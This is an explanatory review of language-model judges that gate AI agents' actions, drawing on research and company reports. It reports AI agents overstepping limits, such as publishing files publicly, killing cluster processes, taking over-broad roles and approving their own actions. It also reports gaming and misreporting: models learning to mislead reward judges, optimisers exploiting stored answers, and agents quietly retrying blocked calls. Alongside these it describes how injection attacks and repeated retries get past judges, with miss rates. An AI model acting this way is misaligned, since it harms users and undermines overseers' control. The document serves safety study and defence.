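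Old logs can't show what an agent will do after a refusal if the earlier gate never refused anything. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) could not tell from a log of 7,200 sessions whether either of two gates that allow retries was acceptable. When they restarted the blocked sessions from saved states and let the agent continue, they reached the same decisions as in live tests, with about half as many agent calls.

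Drift can occur without training on the score or any attempt to get past a refusal. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, describes a customer who confirmed an airline booking. The booking call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without telling the customer, but the gate blocked the second call. *NOMOS* requires fresh authorisation for a retry like this because the new call may differ a lot from what the user approved. Developers can also cause drift if they compare two versions of an agent and keep the one their gate interrupts less often, because they are then selecting on the judge's verdicts, perhaps without noticing.

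### Training against a model's score

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising a score while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between score and quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model earned reward for each criterion the judge marked as met. A panel of three stronger models then looked for criteria that the judge had wrongly marked as met.

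| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the whole panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns of percentages can't be compared with each other, because the first is a share of all criteria and the second is a share of only those the judge had newly marked as met. Figures within the second column can be compared, and they rise until, by the end, most of the criteria that the weaker judge newly marked as met were wrongly marked. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

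A judge can agree closely with a better one on ordinary answers and still fail when a model is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger reference judge. A judge that scored answers immediately reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the reference, and a smaller one that reasoned first reached 0.89. Yet every model trained against a judge without reasoning ended up severely over-optimised, and making the judge larger only delayed this. Most of these models got the top score from their own judge while their scores from the reference fell.

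Models trained against the best reasoning judges also kept scoring well with the reference judge, but when Liu and colleagues read one such model's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead both judges. Its outputs also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so this doesn't show how a judge from another company would have done.

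A developer can therefore draw only limited conclusions from the earlier comparisons with human ratings. A kappa of 0.8 on ordinary tool calls supports using a judge as a gate, but it gives no reason to expect that the judge's score is safe to use as a training reward.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, in contrast, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both views may be right, but for different kinds of error. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many updates, while a consistent mistake rewards the same bad behaviour every time.

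### The nearest tests to an impact judge

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in a setting similar to gates. They trained a small model to explain why a gate had allowed or blocked a tool call. The gate applied fixed rules to 124,416 possible situations, so software could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision and score the explanation on whether it cited them. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731.

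| Reward during training | True score at the end of each run |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact score with 5% random misreadings | 0.821 |
| Exact score with 15% random misreadings | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Formula that checks whether the cited facts are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first run with the formula, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The formula had no penalty for citing irrelevant facts, and the model learned to cite more of them. The judge did no measurable harm. That is encouraging, but it was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, which is much easier than rating the harm from a deletion.

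For the same amount of misranking, rewards that were too generous did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that were too harsh. In a second set of runs, the ratio was 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5) and there was much less damage overall. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. If a developer trains on an impact score, a judge that overrates impact is probably safer than one that underrates it.

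*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) is closer to the topic of impact, because it used a judge to grade an agent's predictions about the effects of its actions. The judge was a far larger model than the agent, but it still gave high marks to some predictions that showed no real understanding.

The "artificial conscience" that Pan and colleagues used in text adventures is the closest example of training against a model's ratings of harm. It sharply reduced the agent's power scores, as measured by the benchmark's own labels. But the agent could only choose from the options each game offered, so it had little opportunity to search for actions that the model would misjudge.

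A direct test of whether agents learn to exploit an impact judge would not be hard to design. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and watched for when a model in training began to exploit them. A researcher could similarly give an impact judge one known blind spot, train an agent against that judge in a sandbox, and count how often the agent takes actions that the blind spot causes the judge to miss.

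### Following only the letter of a rule

Agents can exploit formal measures too. In interference and offsetting, an agent reduces the penalty exactly as the formula defines it and still does what the designer wanted to prevent. A loophole in a formula works every time, while a judge may catch some attempts. But researchers can find and fix some of a formula's loopholes in small worlds, whereas they have to find a judge's weak spots by trial.

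Replacing a formula with a judge doesn't solve this if the judge's rubric is incomplete. Even with their stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, which most of the criteria rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. An impact rubric that covers only damage would similarly miss new access rights.

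### Judges in a self-improvement loop

Over-optimisation doesn't require training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of commercial use of software that rewrites agents' instructions. One model diagnosed an agent's failures, a second proposed new instructions, and a third judged the proposal. Software then ran the agent on test cases and kept the change if the pass rate did not fall. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and compliance, and the tenth covered code quality.

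In early runs on six of the suites, the reported score was far above what the agents could do:

| Suite | Cases | Reported score | True capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
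| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

These large gaps don't show that the judge was inaccurate. The agents had found stored copies of the expected answers, so even a perfect judge would have passed them. Wahi measured the agents' true capability by removing their file access and the stored answers.

One rewrite raised the rate at which the judge passed an agent's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects. Without being told, the optimiser had learned what kind of reasoning the judge would pass.

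Some of the judge's other mistakes were about severity, so they are more relevant to impact. It scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the service would eventually run out of memory and crash. An expert gave it 1. The judge also failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. The judge's scores initially matched the reference scores exactly in 46.3% of cases, and four rewrites of the code-quality rubric did not improve this. Making the judge give reasons before its score raised exact agreement to 51.9%, though another model had supplied most of the reference scores.

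Wahi concludes that a judge should act as an adviser, subordinate to fixed checks. In the resulting system, ordinary code first checks each proposed change for problems such as too many edits or a broken output format, and its rejections are final. The judge can then reject any change that passes. If the judge accepts the change too, the software applies it, reruns the tests, and reverses it if the pass rate drops.

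Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the judge had approved a change that then made the agent worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports not giving a judge the final word. The evidence for the fixed checks is weaker. Two rejections occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the code did. Another entry is a ruined prompt, but Wahi writes elsewhere in the paper that automatic selection had accepted it and only a person caught it. In the contract suites, a language model also decides whether each case passes, so the final test still depends on a judge. Wahi used one model family, mostly small suites and single runs, and reports no comparison with a system that lacked the checks.

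The most useful step in this design was trying a change and reversing it if it failed. An impact gate can't do that with an irreversible action, so it has to rely more on checks made beforehand.

### Defences and their limits

Fixed rules suit the clearest cases. A rule against deleting tables on a live server blocks the twentieth attempt as well as the first, and a low impact score can't override it. But rules only cover what somebody thought to list, and Yang's rules, used alone, missed 22 dangerous scenarios.

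Using several different judges helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. If two judges each miss 2% of harmful actions independently and either can block, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 0.8%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is 33%, the same as with one judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Two judges are therefore likely to make many of the same mistakes. They will also raise more false alarms than one if either can block.

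A second judge may be more useful as a monitor. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades a model's answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores diverge from the second judge's, the developer has a reason to stop training.

Keeping the judge's score out of training removes the most direct pressure, but the agent can still learn from the judge's verdicts if the gate runs during training, because blocked calls will make it fail more tasks and earn less reward. Another approach is to keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes one such system but still calls the robustness of judges under sustained optimisation an open problem.

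Retry limits are easy to add, and their effect is easy to calculate. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, allows two retries after the first proposal at each step. With a 2% miss rate and independent errors, a harmful version has a 5.9% chance of passing within those three proposals, compared with 33% within 20. But over seven such steps the agent can make 21 proposals, which raises the chance to about 35%, so a gate also needs a limit for the whole session. Explaining each refusal helps an honest agent correct its call, as in *LEANGUARD*, but also gives it more information about what the judge accepts. Wahi's optimiser gets three attempts and keeps a record of earlier objections, so a proposal that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be more acceptable to the judge.

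Human audits can catch mistakes that all the models share, if auditors check allowed actions as well as flagged ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that errors among the best-scoring outputs matter most under heavy optimisation. For an impact judge, the best-scoring outputs are the actions it rates as nearly harmless. An audit that finds no harm can still have missed rare cases. The agent may also propose different actions after more training or a change of instructions, so auditors then have to draw a new sample.

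## What systems in use show

A judge's usefulness depends on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates this rate from real traffic. Test suites can't show it, because researchers choose what goes into them. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. Claude then rated each call, using the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

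Claude labelled 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. It labelled 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

### What the 0.8% counts

An irreversible call isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Claude separately scored the risk of each call from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Automatic meeting reminders can't be unsent but averaged 1.7, lower than the 3.6 average for patches to live web applications, which developers can often roll back.

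Anthropic validated Claude's labels against internal data where it could. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message written by a person. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. The article gives no error rate for the irreversible label, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the API traffic to check that label.

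Some of the calls may have changed nothing. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude orders goes through or is part of a simulation, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Claude could also have missed irreversible calls, because a call to a company's own tool may have permanent effects that can't be seen from the tool's name or the conversation.

The study also can't show how many sessions contain an irreversible action, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of sessions with 100 calls would contain at least one. That figure would be much lower if irreversible calls were concentrated in a few sessions, as when an agent emails a whole mailing list. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Software engineering accounts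 for nearly half of the sample, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times before it does anything irreversible. The share of irreversible calls could be much higher for an agent that mainly writes to customers.

The article does not report how many of the irreversible calls had human involvement. The 73% figure is for all calls, and every irreversible call could be among the 27% with no apparent human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

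In Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. Monitoring may suit most coding, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

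### False alarms when irreversible actions are rare

Suppose 0.8% of 10,000 calls are irreversible, and a judge has, for illustration, a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The judge catches 72 of the 80 irreversible calls and misses 8, but it also wrongly flags 496 of the other 9,920. Only 72 of its 568 flags, or 13%, are right. For half of its flags to be right at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

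The 0.8% is itself the output of a model acting as a judge, so the same arithmetic applies to it:

labelled share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With a 10% miss rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the true share is 0.003/0.895, or about 0.34%. More than six in ten of the calls that Claude labelled irreversible would then be reversible. Other invented error rates give very different answers:

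| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True share of irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.78% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.40% |

The large sample doesn't correct for false alarms. With nearly a million independent calls, chance would move the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points, but if half a percentage point of it were false alarms, the true share would be less than half the reported one. Checking a few hundred of the flagged calls by hand would settle much of the question, but privacy rules prevented that. Some doubt might remain even then, since the annotators in the phone study often disagreed about reversibility.

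The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that few calls in this traffic are irreversible, but it isn't a precise estimate. A developer who wants to predict a gate's workload would do better to label a sample of their own agent's calls.

### What companies ask their judges

Most companies that have described their judges ask them about authorisation at least as much as about impact. Magentic-UI (Mozannar et al.) is an exception. Its prompt is mainly about an action's effects, and includes an instruction to require approval when the judge is unsure.

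In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the judge checks whether the user's request justifies the action, and is more lenient when a mistake would matter less (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). In Google's browser, a model called the User Alignment Critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks the agent can use. A second agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

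| System | Main question for the judge | What the judge gets |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Is the action irreversible, harmful or impactful? | The action and the history |
| Cursor | Does the user's request justify the risk? | The action, its context, and any project files it opens |
| Claude Code | Did the user authorise this? | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the code repository |
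| Chrome | Does the action serve the user's goal? | A description of the action, without raw web content |
| Codex | Is it safe to let this action leave the sandbox? | The planned action and recent context |

Claude Code's judge also has to consider impact. Anthropic gives it more than twenty default rules on what to block. Some cover irreversible loss, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Others cover the agent gaining power, such as by searching for usable passwords or changing its own permissions. The judge first checks an action against these rules, then looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user wanted, so a clear request can permit a destructive action. But Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the judge should never approve, which includes sending secrets outside the company.

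Asking whether the user authorised an action avoids some needless interruptions. If a user asks an agent to delete a particular table, the deletion is irreversible but wanted, and a judge of reversibility alone would interrupt it needlessly. However, an agent can also do lasting damage while serving the user's goal, for example by ordering a shirt in the wrong size. Chrome handles this with separate checks. The agent needs confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It should also pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, though Parker says only that it "will try to". Google's account includes no error rates for the critic or for these pauses.

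### Magentic-UI in tests

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions to leak the user's private keys. None succeeded with the default settings. This is weak evidence that the judge works, because it was only one of several defences. In 15 of the attacks, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. In another, it printed the machine's environment variables, which often include secret keys, but the sandbox contained no keys.

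When Mozannar and colleagues switched the defences off in the code, planted instructions could make the agent leak private keys and create a lasting access key for GitHub. The agent could also log in to Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions. The defences are necessary as a group, but the researchers didn't report a test with only the judge removed.

They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, an action that *WebGuard*'s annotators had also classed as low-risk. Two found the number of approval requests about right, and two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. Four wanted another option besides approving and refusing. The study is too small to show how common each view is, but it suggests that no single threshold for requesting approval would satisfy everyone.

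### Why Cursor's judge may open files

A judge can't tell whether the command `python script.py` is safe without knowing what the script contains. Cursor therefore lets its judge read files, search them and list folders before it gives a verdict. This also exposes the judge to any instructions an attacker has planted in those files. Gomes and McPeak don't report how well the judge resists such instructions.

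Anthropic chose the opposite trade-off when it removed tool results from its judge's input. The judge can still evaluate a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the tool call that created the file contains the script's text. A script already on disk is harder to evaluate, although the default rules cover running code copied from outside sources.

Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's judge on about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, which they reduced to 6,122 labelled rows. They added invented cases of rarer dangers, such as an agent changing live data. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the judge allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the policy was vague and rewrote it. A more consistent judge is also harder for an agent to get past by retrying.

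Cursor reports that in ordinary use its judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. These figures measure inconvenience rather than safety, because a judge that blocked 4% of actions at random would have the same block rate. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the judge allows an action it should have blocked.

Speed also influenced the design, because the agent has to wait for each verdict. Gomes and McPeak expected models that reason less to be faster, but some took longer because they had trouble interpreting the policy. They chose a small model with enough reasoning to reach clear decisions.

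### Error rates for Claude Code's judge

Anthropic has published much more about its own judge, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic reported these results when the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 calls by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
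|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. If 10,000 calls included ten of these, then at the reported rates the first stage alone would stop about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. Both stages together would stop about eight and raise 40. Adding the second stage removes around 800 false alarms but lets one more overeager action through, which is a good tradeoff for ordinary coding but maybe not for a live database.

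The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. A judge that assessed only impact would probably have stopped many of these actions. Anthropic tried a version that received only the tool calls, and it had the lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

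The judge can also miss commands that are dangerous on their face. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic also reports how the verdicts overlapped:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The judge did far better than the testers. If a tester had also reviewed each command the judge allowed, this would have caught only 6 of the judge's 116 misses. This result casts doubt on routine human approval as a backup, at least under that experiment's conditions.

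Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the judge. The difference is encouraging, but users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on the model's grading and apply only to flagged sessions.

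The judge uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that companies bill for) per tool call. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them in August 2026, when it announced that the judge would become the default on several plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside companies that tested the judge for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the judge more facts, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the judge now caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. This is some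 of the best evidence that missing facts cause a judge's errors, and that supplying them helps.

Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or sending money to a fraudster. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the judge switched on. But with every permission check switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the agents themselves provided most of the protection and left the judge almost nothing to prevent.

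The difference was larger for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, which also runs the agent in a sandbox. Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had tuned their attacks against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of these figures measures how often attacks tuned against the system under test would succeed.

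### Calls that never reach the judge

A published miss rate applies only to calls that the judge reviews. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review by its judge, on the grounds that developers can check such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. That is reasonable for committed work, but version control can't restore changes that nobody had committed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer for Codex checks an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. An agent with permission to write to a folder could therefore ruin the files in it without review.

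Users also switch off checks themselves. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules while the judge is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip it. A judge that misses 17% of overeager actions is still a large improvement for users who had turned off every check, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who had been reading every command carefully.

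### Actions that judges stopped

Anthropic describes three internal incidents in which its judge stopped an agent. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand *pods*, small units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. In the third, the billing request described earlier, Claude chose a role that was far too powerful.

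The billing case is a rare example of a judge in real use catching a power gain. The judge could compare the role with the much smaller one that the user had asked for, so it didn't have to measure power in general. Many requests don't state a limit so clearly.

In Anthropic's log of earlier incidents, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. In an example adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A model judging reversibility would need to know whose job it was and whether its owner could restart it.

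These accounts can't show how often judges prevent serious harm. Anthropic describes in detail actions that its judge stopped, but gives no comparable account of damage that followed an approval, although its miss rates imply that some dangerous actions get through. One of its customers, Gusto, finds that about 10% of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic calls this evidence that the judge is useful, but that depends on how many of the refusals were correct, which we don't know. A more informative record would also list the approvals that people later regretted and what it took to repair the damage.

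### From single calls to sequences

Companies have begun to give judges more than one action at a time. Claude Code's judge treats a chain of commands as a single action. If an agent writes a script that assembles a command, the judge evaluates the assembled command. This prevents an agent from hiding a deletion inside a harmless-looking call.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does may look authorised. Anthropic's judge therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and can refuse it. After the second agent finishes, the judge reviews its full history of actions, but can only attach a warning to the results because the actions have already run.

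Chrome limits sequences differently. For each task, Google's design keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may click or type. This stops an agent that has read private data on one site from carrying it to an unrelated site, even if each step looks harmless. The initial version, as Parker describes it, keeps a single list of sites where the agent may both read and act. Chrome also uses fixed rules to stop the agent from opening web addresses it has made up, since these could contain private data.

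None of these companies describes keeping a running total of impact or gives an error rate for harm that builds up over many individually acceptable calls. Anthropic can't keep such a total for its API because it can't reliably link the calls into sessions, so the businesses that build agents on the API would have to keep it themselves.
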